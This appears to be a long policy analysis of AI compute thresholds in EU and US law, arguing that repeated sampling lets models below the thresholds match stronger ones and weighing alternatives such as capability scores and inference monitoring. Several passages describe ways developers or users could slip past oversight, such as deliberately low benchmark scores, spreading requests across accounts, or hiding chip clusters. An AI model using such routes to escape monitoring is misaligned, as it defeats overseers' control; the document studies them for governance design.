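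David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, criticized the draft as too broad. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, EconoTimes reports, he added that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the training compute of the leading models, and that the costs could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller developers. How many small firms the threshold would affect depends partly on whether the final bill also has a revenue or spending test.

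The hundredfold gap that Sacks criticises also makes a 10²⁵ threshold harder to get around by repeated sampling. A model just below that threshold would have to make up for a hundredfold shortfall in training compute to match the leading models. By the estimates described earlier, this takes roughly 700 to 10,000 times the usual inference compute, and it may be impossible for tasks whose answers are hard to check. A model just below 10²⁶ has only a tenfold shortfall, for which 27 to 100 times the usual inference compute might be enough. A higher threshold exempts more small firms, but it also exempts models that need far fewer samples to catch up.

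Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader appeal on the day of Sacks's later remarks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for federal legislation:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
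- pacing the frontier of AI

Embedded evaluators could see how many samples a company draws when it uses its own models, which is hard to learn from outside. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026) expects that to improve a bill's chances, though the White House may resist it, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

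### The EU and US rules compared

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating answers during reinforcement learning | Probably counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Unclear | Unclear |
| Generating answers for users | Almost certainly doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
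| Route to models below the line | The Commission can designate them | None without a new law | None; the regulator can only raise the line |

### Verdicts on the four cases

These verdicts multiply the earlier FLOP figures by ten, to put the models in the same position relative to the US threshold.

In case A, a developer trains a model with 8×10²⁵ FLOP and sells a mode that draws a thousand answers and returns the best. Neither state law covers the model, even if the developer has billions in revenue and also makes larger models, because the duties apply only to frontier models. To match the leaders, the model needs to make up a factor of 12.5 in training compute, compared with 125 in the EU version of the case. That would take about 37 times the usual inference by Ord's rule of thumb, and about 156 times by Villalobos and Atkinson's rate for easily checked answers, so a thousand answers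 might well be enough on suitable tasks. Under state law, both the fourth and the fifth premise hold in this case. A 10²⁵ threshold like Anthropic's would cover this model, but not the original one with 8×10²⁴ FLOP.

Case B, in which a third party builds the same system on an open-weight model, has the same result. Lowering the threshold would only partly help here. Both state laws define deploying a model as making it available for uses that include "combination with other software", which describes the sampling system well. If the model were above the threshold, its original developer would have duties when releasing it. The third party would still have none, because it hasn't trained anything.

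The developer in case C uses 3×10²⁵ FLOP to generate answers, keeps a tenth of them and trains the model on those, which takes another 9×10²⁴ FLOP. The model's total is about 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, above the threshold, if generating the answers counts, but only 8.9×10²⁵ if it doesn't. The EU guidelines would count all of this computation, but under the state laws the fourth premise is unsettled. Had the developer used reinforcement learning instead, generating the answers would almost certainly count. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of computation on sampling for much the same purpose, and only one of their models might legally be a frontier model.

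In case D, the model is above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer tests it with one attempt per task although customers will make thousands of attempts. If the developer's revenue is below $500 million, neither California nor New York requires it to assess catastrophic risks. A large developer must assess them, but a single-attempt test breaks the law only if the developer promised a better test in its framework or published misleading statements. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories should match the effort of realistic misusers when they test. A developer has to meet that standard in California and New York only if it has adopted it.

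## Whether a threshold used as a first filter has to catch these models

A model below the legal thresholds can still improve considerably when someone draws a thousand answers from it. Defenders of thresholds can accept this and reply that it seldom matters. Heim and Koessler want a threshold to be only an "initial filter", an easy way to pick out models for closer testing. The test results then determine what the developer has to do. On this view, missing a model is a problem only if the model is dangerous.

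### How the filter is meant to work

Heim and Koessler base their case on three correlations. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting text, models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. None of these correlations is exact, so compute is a crude guide to risk, and Heim and Koessler conclude that only fairly light duties should depend on it. They would use compute to decide who must notify a regulator and test a model, and test results to decide which safeguards the developer ultimately needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

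Regulators use simple filters in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models with the most training compute, so regulators should test those first. Without a filter, developers would have to run thousands of evaluations on models very unlikely to be dangerous, which would be too expensive for start-ups, though not for large companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that some duties, such as registering a model, cost so little that a crude filter does hardly any harm. *Decentralized Training and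 the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is critical of thresholds but accepts that they were good enough for getting the leading companies to talk to the government, though not for rules that impose real costs.

These arguments work much better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous models below it. Testing can show that a model above the threshold is harmless, though this takes some time and money. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the second stage can't correct the mistake. The defence therefore also depends on the factual claim that models below the threshold are not dangerous, even with as many samples as their users can afford.

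Heim and Koessler support this claim by arguing that improvements made after pre-training are unlikely to let a model catch up with models trained on orders of magnitude more compute. Some of these improvements also work better on larger models. The results of the sampling studies described earlier are mostly consistent with their argument, except on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

### The critics

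Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker points out that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and on a public leaderboard of open models, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Hooker also objects that training compute leaves out improvements made at inference time, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names best-of-n sampling as one of them.

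The comparisons of small and large models are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are based on parameter counts rather than training compute. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took more than twice as much compute to train as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Small models have improved partly because developers train them on far more text, which a FLOP threshold takes into account. Hooker also credits better data and training methods, which the threshold doesn't measure.

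Hooker's objection to where lawmakers set the threshold is harder to answer. None of the policies explains why it uses 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler agree that the right level is very uncertain, but they expect the link between compute and risk to change gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

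Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, worries more about regulators' ability to keep track of developers. While progress came from larger pre-training runs, only a few companies could afford them, and regulators could roughly predict the results. If larger runs stop producing gains, many more developers could reach the limit of pre-training and look for different ways past it. Caputo expects the EU's 10²⁵ cutoff to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission lacks the staff to examine every model individually.

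Developers are still scaling up training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. They don't necessarily fall below the thresholds, since some open-weight models are very large.

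In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published a joint article on what a count of training compute leaves out or undervalues. When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute. The article describes several other sources of capability that have since become more important:

- Reasoning training gives large gains for little compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, after what was probably less than 10% more training compute. Part of the gain came from longer answers.
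- Distillation passes on the benefit of a larger model's training. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train.
- Synthetic data can take a lot of compute to generate. For Microsoft's phi-4, this came to about a quarter of the pre-training budget.
- Reward models guide reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers credited them, along with a "universal verifier", for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.
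- Tools such as web search and a coding environment add capability after training.

Some of these also make repeated sampling more effective. A distilled model may start with a better chance of solving each task, and a better reward model is more likely to pick out the correct answer. Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model and the reward model doesn't count. A developer could therefore use most of its compute to train those two, then sell a small model that relies on repeated sampling and report a modest compute total for it.

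But the article does not reject thresholds. Its authors expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in models with the most compute, and they accept that compute could identify which models deserve scrutiny even if it doesn't measure exactly how capable they are. They worry that it may become a poor guide even to which models deserve scrutiny.

### How many models are on each side

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models from 12 developers. Another 22 models may belong on it. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10²⁶, have estimates above 10²⁶. The Claude estimate is speculative, and the true figure could be as low as 5×10²⁵. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is now Grok 4's, at about 5×10²⁶. This is half the 10²⁷ that EconoTimes gives for the leading models, but developers rarely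 publish these figures.

These counts support the claim that thresholds burden few developers, at least so far. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Lawmakers will have to raise their thresholds to keep the number of regulated models small.

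Some capable models are already below the EU threshold, probably including OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders can't easily be sure because they often have to infer training compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI checked this method, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9×10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5×10²⁵, wrongly placing it above the threshold. A regulator that can demand the developer's records doesn't have to rely on such estimates.

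The model with the most compute is not always the strongest either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. This matters little for a 10²⁵ threshold, which Claude Opus 4 exceeds by a wide margin, but more for a 10²⁶ threshold, which it may not exceed.

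### What DeepSeek-R1 shows

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, is the usual example of a strong model that the EU threshold misses. Pre-training its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3.3×10²⁴ of its roughly 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The first figure comes from applying the usual formula to the 37 billion parameters DeepSeek-V3 uses per token and the 14.8 trillion tokens it was trained on.

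Epoch AI estimated that the main round of reinforcement learning took another 6.1×10²³ FLOP. It had to guess how many answers the model wrote at each training step, and assumed 65,536. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or 512 in total, and trained for slightly more steps than Epoch AI assumed. With Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged, the estimate falls to about 6×10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pre-training compute. If the answers were longer than Epoch AI assumed, that share would be higher, but total training compute would still be about a third of the EU threshold.

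This small addition had a large effect. DeepSeek first made a version called R1-Zero by applying only reinforcement learning to the V3 base model. During this training, its score on the 2024 AIME with a single answer per problem rose about 62 percentage points, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Repeated sampling, with a majority vote among 16 answers per problem, added about 9 more points, bringing the score to 86.7%.

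Repeated sampling contributed to R1 during training, in reinforcement learning and again when DeepSeek trained the final version on a filtered selection of sampled answers. R1 is therefore closer to case C, where the developer uses sampling to improve the model, than to cases A and B, where the user's system does the sampling.

R1 is still a problem for the defence of the threshold as a first filter. Epoch AI judged it roughly equal to o1, which did better on 6 of the 11 benchmarks with published scores for both. OpenAI had already demonstrated the stronger o3, so R1 did not match the most advanced model in existence. But it came close to one of the leading models on the market with a third of the EU threshold's compute. Matching o1 on benchmarks doesn't make R1 dangerous, but whether it counts as dangerous depends on the standard of danger the threshold is supposed to apply.

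### Relative and absolute danger

Much of the dispute mixes two standards for deciding which models need scrutiny. Under a relative standard, they are the models near the current frontier, because nobody yet knows what those models can do. Under an absolute standard, they include any model that can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, no matter how many stronger models exist.

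A compute filter suits the relative standard fairly well, despite exceptions such as R1. The leading models usually have the most training compute, and their users can also draw many samples. If sampling improves all models by a similar amount, their order stays the same. The EU Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is relative. Hooker's proposal to tie the threshold to a percentile of each year's models would also follow the frontier.

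The absolute standard is harder to meet with a fixed threshold. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so smaller models eventually gain abilities that only the leading models had, and repeated sampling lets them do so sooner. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger therefore has to fall over time, whereas following the frontier requires raising it. The *Transformer* article in defence of thresholds mentions this choice but leaves it open. Heim and Koessler add that the dangerous level can also change, for example if defences against cyberattacks improve.

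Defenders of thresholds can reply that testing the leading models gives warning of new abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that this warning gives people time to prepare defences before those abilities spread. The amount of time depends partly on repeated sampling.

Suppose a leading model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP first shows a dangerous ability in single answers in month 0. The article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Suppose this continues, the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year, and sampling is worth a tenfold increase in training compute for every model. The warning time would then be:

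| | Tests of leading models reveal the ability | Users can get it from a model just below 10²⁵ FLOP | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses sampling | Month 0 | Month 60 | 60 months |
| Users and testers use sampling | 11 months earlier | Month 30 | 41 months |
| Only users use sampling | Month 0 | Month 30 | 30 months |

Repeated sampling shortens the warning even when testers use it too. The leading models improve tenfold in 11 months because they gain from both better algorithms and more compute, while a model that has to stay below a fixed threshold gains only from better algorithms and takes 30 months to improve as much. Testing the leading models with realistic numbers of samples therefore recovers 11 of the 30 months of warning that sampling would otherwise remove.

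The actual warning time could be much shorter. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train, and thinks o1 was probably built on a model at least as capable. Within months, R1 roughly matched o1 with less than a tenth of GPT-4o's estimated training compute. At the assumed rate of progress, a saving that large would take more than 30 months. Reasoning training was a new method with unusually large gains, so this pace may not be typical, but anyone who relies on a filter for early warning has to allow for such jumps.

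### Evidence of a dangerous model below the line

The strongest evidence against the filter defence would be a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP that is safe when someone draws one answer but dangerous when they draw many. The examples proponents give are hypothetical. Ord describes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and Caparelli Piochi describes a cybersecurity agent that uses a below-threshold model to probe a target repeatedly.

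The existing experiments each provide only part of the evidence. Brown and colleagues drew thousands of samples from small models, but tested them on mathematics and programming rather than dangerous tasks. AISI tested cyber abilities, but mostly varied the length of each attempt. To settle the question, researchers could take a model with known training compute below the threshold and give it one attempt, then thousands, at the tests developers use to identify dangerous models. Cyberattacks would be the natural place to start, because a successful break-in needs no separate check to confirm that it worked.

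Regulators could allow for sampling gains in advance by setting a lower threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest that a threshold could be about an order of magnitude lower than current models seem to require, to allow for future improvements made after pre-training. If models became dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP when giving one answer per task, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover sampling gains worth up to a tenfold increase in training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate gains within that margin for tasks whose answers are hard to check. They estimate that sampling could be worth a thousandfold increase for cyberattacks, which would require a threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

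According to Epoch AI's counts from mid-2025, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covered two models with known estimates, and a threshold of 10²⁵ covered 33. A threshold of 10²³ would have covered at least 324. Few regulators could examine that many models closely, so a threshold that low could carry only light duties, such as registration.

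## Proposed alternatives to training compute

A threshold low enough to allow for every gain from sampling would cover hundreds of models, most of them harmless. Researchers have therefore proposed other measures to use alongside training compute or in its place. Some count inference compute as well as training compute, or set extra thresholds for certain kinds of training. Others measure what a model can do, how many people use it or how large its developer is. Still others would have companies monitor inference as it happens.

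Training compute is hard to improve on because it is known early and is easy to check and calculate. A better measure would have to reflect the gains from repeated sampling while keeping most of these advantages and being no easier to game.

### Adding inference to the total

The most direct remedy is to count both kinds of compute. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, suggest a weighted sum of logarithms:

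score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Because the formula uses logarithms, every tenfold increase in either kind of compute adds a fixed amount to the score. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the formula imperfect and give no values for a and b. Ord's rule of thumb has the same form, with a = 1 and b = 0.7.

The weights decide the result. Take the model from case A, trained with 8×10²⁴ FLOP, with a mode that draws 1,000 answers per question. Suppose a is 1 and inference compute is measured as a multiple of one ordinary answer, so that a model giving single answers keeps its training-compute figure. The case A model then ranks with models trained on this much compute:

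| Weight b | Equivalent training compute | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6×10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 6.4×10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 2.5×10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes |

At one end of the table the model barely passes the EU threshold, and at the other it equals the leading models. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates imply a weight b of about 0.7 when answers are hard to check and 0.5 when they are easy to check, but the 0.7 weight holds for only one order of magnitude of training compute. No single value of b can express that limit, because the sum keeps growing with the number of samples. At b = 0.7, a model trained with 10²² FLOP would almost match the leading models on this measure by drawing ten million answers, even if those answers were useless.

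A law would also have to define inference compute. If the definition covered a model's total use, a chatbot with a million times as many customers would gain 4.2 orders of magnitude at b = 0.7 without becoming any more capable. If the definition covered compute per task, the provider would have to know which requests belong to the same task. Ord's more basic objection is that existing thresholds are meant to identify dangerous objects, while a threshold that includes inference would depend on how people use them. The same open-weight model could exceed the threshold for one user but not for another.

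Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) avoids the weights by setting separate limits on training and inference. In its example, training may use at most 10²⁷ FLOP, and inference may run at no more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the speed of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed. The inference limit would restrict very large deployments, but it would restrict hardly anyone who wants many answers to one question. A 100-billion-parameter model uses 2×10¹⁷ FLOP to generate a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each, so a system at the limit could answer 500 such questions every second.

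Aguirre's way of counting training compute would close a different gap, the one left by distillation. It counts the compute used to train the larger model toward the distilled model's total, whereas the EU guidelines leave it out. A small model that imitated one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore be over the training limit, no matter how often it was sampled.

### A lower line for models trained to reason

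Ord suggests keeping the training-compute threshold but adding a lower one. The rules would cover models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and models above a smaller figure, such as 10²⁴, if their post-training prepared them to use a lot of inference. DeepSeek-R1, with about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, is the obvious candidate for the second group.

A developer would know before release whether its model was covered, and a regulator could check the training records. The number of covered models would also be manageable, at least at first. MIRI's draft agreement, discussed below, counts between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and not all of them had this kind of post-training.

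But the lower threshold works much better for long reasoning than for repeated sampling, which needs no special training. If the developer in case A sold a thousand-answer mode for a model that had never learned to reason at length, the rules would still not cover the model. The threshold would also require a legal definition of training that enables high inference compute. Nearly all current post-training rewards correct answers in some way, and a developer could argue that longer answers were a side effect. Ord accepts that the change would add complexity and blur the clear boundary that makes thresholds attractive.

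### A separate line for post-training

MIRI, the institute that wants to ban large training runs, uses an extra line for a different purpose. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets three figures:

- Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- They would ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP.
- They would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it started, and inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve it.

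The post-training threshold exists because many models above 10²⁴ FLOP are already public. Governments can't stop people from using copies they have downloaded, but they might be able to stop large modifications. The threshold applies to changes to a model's parameters, so the compute used to sample from an unmodified model would never reach it.

The line might also miss the training that makes long reasoning possible. The revised estimate given earlier puts R1's main round of reinforcement learning at about 6×10²¹ FLOP, below even the reporting line. Epoch AI's original estimate of 6.1×10²³ would put it well above the ban threshold. A developer knows its own figure, but outsiders trying to detect a violation could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

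The treaty does restrict inference indirectly, through hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Clusters within this limit could still do a lot of sampling. Generating the 10,000 long answers in the earlier example with a 91-billion-parameter model took 1.8×10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s at 40% of full speed could do in about 50 minutes.

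Undeclared clusters are also hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the enforcement measures in eight treaty proposals and ask at what size each stops working. They expect monitoring of declared chips and tracking of new ones to keep working as thresholds fall, but not detection of hidden chips. Satellites reliably find facilities of about 10,000 H100s or more, roughly 600 times the treaty's limit. A hundred hidden H100s could complete a post-training run of 10²³ FLOP in about a month.

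MIRI's draft acknowledges that it depends on progress continuing to require large training runs, and cites inference scaling as an early sign that this may change.

### One score from many benchmarks

A regulator that cares about capability could measure it directly. The EU AI Act already permits this, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an outside study on how to do it. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, reduce the results of several benchmarks to one number, using a statistical method called principal component analysis. Their example works as follows:

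1. Test 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (programming).
2. Put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by its spread.
3. Find the weighted combination of the four results on which the models differ most. This is the first principal component, and it accounts for 69% of the variation between models.
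4. Treat a model's value on that component as its general capability.
5. Choose a reference model, and place every model that scores at least as high in the regulated class.

With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The study uses GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as its reference model, but says that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. The largest version of Mistral's model scored 0.94. A gain of less than two percentage points on GPQA would have put it above the threshold, so even a small benefit from sampling could change a model's status.

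However, the proposed test conditions rule out such gains. A model answers each question once, or three times with the results averaged. Averaging makes the measurement steadier but gives no credit for the best answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose these conditions because they want to compare models rather than find the most each one can do. This is reasonable for ranking models, but it means the case A model would get the same score with or without its thousand-answer mode.

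R1's ranking shows how much the inference budget matters. It came 31st of the 33 models, below several small models from 2023 and 2024, because it kept running out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, came fifth. The study describes R1's test as broken and the whole table as a proof of concept. A regulator that set its token limit too low could similarly underrate every model that reasons at length.

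The study proposes testing in stages to save money. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and one that passed would next need at least 40% on GPQA and 45% on MATH. The developer would run expensive tests of the model as an agent only if it passed both stages. GPT-4o mini scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, so it would fail the first stage, and its performance on programming tasks with many attempts would go untested. Another study in the same series, by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), recommends reserving costly safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. If single attempts determine which models pass, a model that becomes dangerous only with repeated sampling may never reach the safety tests.

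Reducing a model's abilities to one number can also hide large differences between them. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that it is inconsistent to say language models have only one to three underlying abilities while also observing that they are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Hobbhahn and colleagues can reply that removing any one benchmark hardly changed their ranking, but they tested every model under much the same conditions. Repeated sampling could greatly improve a model's ability to break into computers while barely changing its average score.

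The score is practical to use because a developer can calculate it before release and a regulator can rerun the public benchmarks. The study suggests treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. It also recommends updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, since HumanEval might already have been too easy by May 2025.

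Developers could try to score badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect that the desire to impress customers will discourage this, and they propose using the regulator's own result if it is higher. Repeated sampling weakens the commercial incentive to report a high score, because a developer could truthfully give the regulator a modest single-attempt score and advertise the result with a thousand attempts.

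### Dangerous-capability tests at several budgets

Caparelli Piochi would make the inference budget part of the rules. The proposal has three parts:

- Providers declare the largest reasoning budget that anyone can set for a single call to the model, and back this up with signed technical specifications and logs.
- They run tests for dangerous capabilities at that maximum as well as at smaller budgets.
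- For high-risk uses, they keep the model's full reasoning and show it to auditors on request.

Caparelli Piochi would add these requirements to the EU's code of practice as technical annexes, and argues that none of them needs a research breakthrough. Of these requirements, the tests matter most for repeated sampling because they measure danger directly. They are meant to prevent the failure in Case D, in which a developer tests with one attempt and customers make thousands.

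However, the declaration limits only the budget per call. If the maximum is 10,000 tokens, a user could still use ten million on one problem by making a thousand calls. Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent can make hundreds of calls for a single task and that tests of single calls miss what results. To cover repeated sampling, the declared budget would have to apply to a whole task, including parallel answers and repeated calls.

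Testing at several numbers of attempts costs no more than testing at the highest number alone. Testers who record 1,000 attempts at a task can use the group-counting formula given earlier to estimate the chance of success with 1, 10 or 100 attempts as well. But the highest number can be expensive. AISI's long cyber tests cost about $10 per attempt on average, and at that rate 1,000 attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $700,000. If testers only need to know whether the model can solve a task, they can reduce the cost by stopping once it does.

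Outsiders can repeat these tests if they have access to the model. A developer could still game them by using poor tools or by declaring a lower budget than customers have. Regulators could detect an understated budget more easily for a model sold online, because they could buy access and try to exceed the declared limit.

### When there is no maximum

Nobody can declare a true maximum number of samples for an open-weight model, because anyone with the parameters can keep drawing answers for as long as they have chips and electricity. Caparelli Piochi would therefore ask only for written disclosure. Critics can fairly object that disclosing a limit is meaningless if no one has to obey it.

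The objection rules out the declaration but not the tests, because testers only need to know what the people they worry about could plausibly spend, not the most that any user could ever spend. The EU's code of practice already approaches misuse this way. Suppose testers decide that a criminal group would pay up to $10,000 to break into one target, and each attempt costs $10. They should then test with 1,000 attempts, and also publish the results for smaller numbers of attempts so that others can see whether success was still rising.

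Tests of an open-weight model also need to allow for future drops in the cost of running it, because its developer can't withdraw it. If that cost halves every year, the $10,000 that buys 1,000 attempts at a task today will buy 8,000 three years from now. Running 8,000 attempts at each of 70 tasks at today's prices would cost $5.6 million. Forecasting the result from 1,000 attempts per task is much cheaper but less reliable.

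A finite test can't show that an open-weight model is safe at every budget. Testing a closed model has a similar weakness, since a determined user can get around usage limits by opening more accounts, but the provider can lower those limits when new evidence appears.

### Counting users

Another Joint Research Centre study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who only reads an article that the chatbot wrote.

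Every month, companies that offer models to the public or to their own staff would report how many users had sent each model more than a set number of requests. For websites without registration, they would count IP addresses instead. The regulator would add up the figures for each model across companies. Röttger and colleagues expect the reporting duty to start at thousands of users, and they expect a model's reach to become relevant to systemic risk at millions of users. By contrast, Annex XIII of the AI Act presumes a high market impact at 10,000 business users.

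Measuring a model's reach addresses a different danger. A model with a slight political or cultural bias does little harm to one user but may influence a society when millions rely on it, even if it is far from the frontier. Röttger and colleagues don't think that reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

This measure barely reflects repeated sampling, since someone who draws a million answers in search of a working cyberattack counts as one user. The study discusses counting requests, which would reflect sampling better, but favors counting people because one person can make many requests. The measure also leaves out individuals who run a model on their own machines for personal use. The number of users is unknown before release, and a regulator would depend on companies to report it. A company could also lower its counts by spreading customers over several versions of a model, because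 each version is counted separately.

### Regulating the developer

The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching duties to companies rather than to models. A company that spends enough on AI research would have to manage the risks of its work as a whole. California and New York already use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties, but only after a model has passed their compute threshold. A purely entity-based law would apply without a compute threshold.

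This approach would catch many models that a compute threshold misses. If a large company sold a thousand-answer mode for a small model, the company's duties would cover it. They could also cover models used only internally, which Ord sees as a reason to consider the approach, since a company might use heavy inference to train much better models without telling anyone outside. Spending and revenue are also easy to establish in advance from accounts that companies already keep.

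However, research spending doesn't measure what any model can do, and a small company could build a strong system with little money. The 8×10²⁴ FLOP in case A would cost about $11 million, assuming H100s run at 40% of full speed and cost $2 an hour each. That is far below a spending threshold of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't pay even that much. Companies could also try to stay under the threshold by moving research into a separate firm or recording it as something else, so a law would have to include affiliates and define research spending carefully.

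Entity-based rules also leave open what a company must do about sampling. Someone still has to decide how many attempts the company's tests should allow. These rules could therefore determine which companies run the tests at several sampling budgets, but they couldn't replace those tests.

### Watching inference itself

Ansari lists twenty mechanisms for governing the use of models directly. Six monitor inference, for example by counting tokens or identifying the customer. Seven verify what happened, for example by proving which model produced an answer. Seven enforce limits, such as caps on the number of requests, filters on the output and a switch that stops a running system.

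Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty mechanisms "currently deployable", meaning that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The rating doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on the mechanism, or that it would withstand attempts to defeat it. For example, providers record the tokens in every request because they charge for them, but these billing records are not yet audited reports to a government. Two more mechanisms could be ready within two to three years, two need further research, and one, measuring the power used for each answer, is speculative. A second person rated seven of the twenty and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

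Token counts, account identity and caps on requests are the three deployable mechanisms that matter most for repeated sampling. Together they would let a provider detect and stop a customer who requested 10,000 answers to the same question. But a customer who spread those requests over 100 accounts and ten days would make only ten per account per day, which looks like ordinary use.

Ansari tests each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of skill and resources with four roles: the developer, the company that runs the model, the user, and someone who modifies the model or builds software around it. Token counting is adequate against three of the twelve, partly adequate against one, inadequate against two and irrelevant to six. No mechanism is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Someone who trains a model further can remove any safeguards built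 into it, although controls on the provider's platform may survive.

These ratings assume that a commercial provider runs the model. When people run open-weight models on their own hardware, nobody else counts the tokens or caps the requests. A cloud company could identify customers who rent its chips, but it would be unlikely to notice someone renting a hundred chips for half an hour, which is enough to generate the 10,000 long answers in the earlier example.

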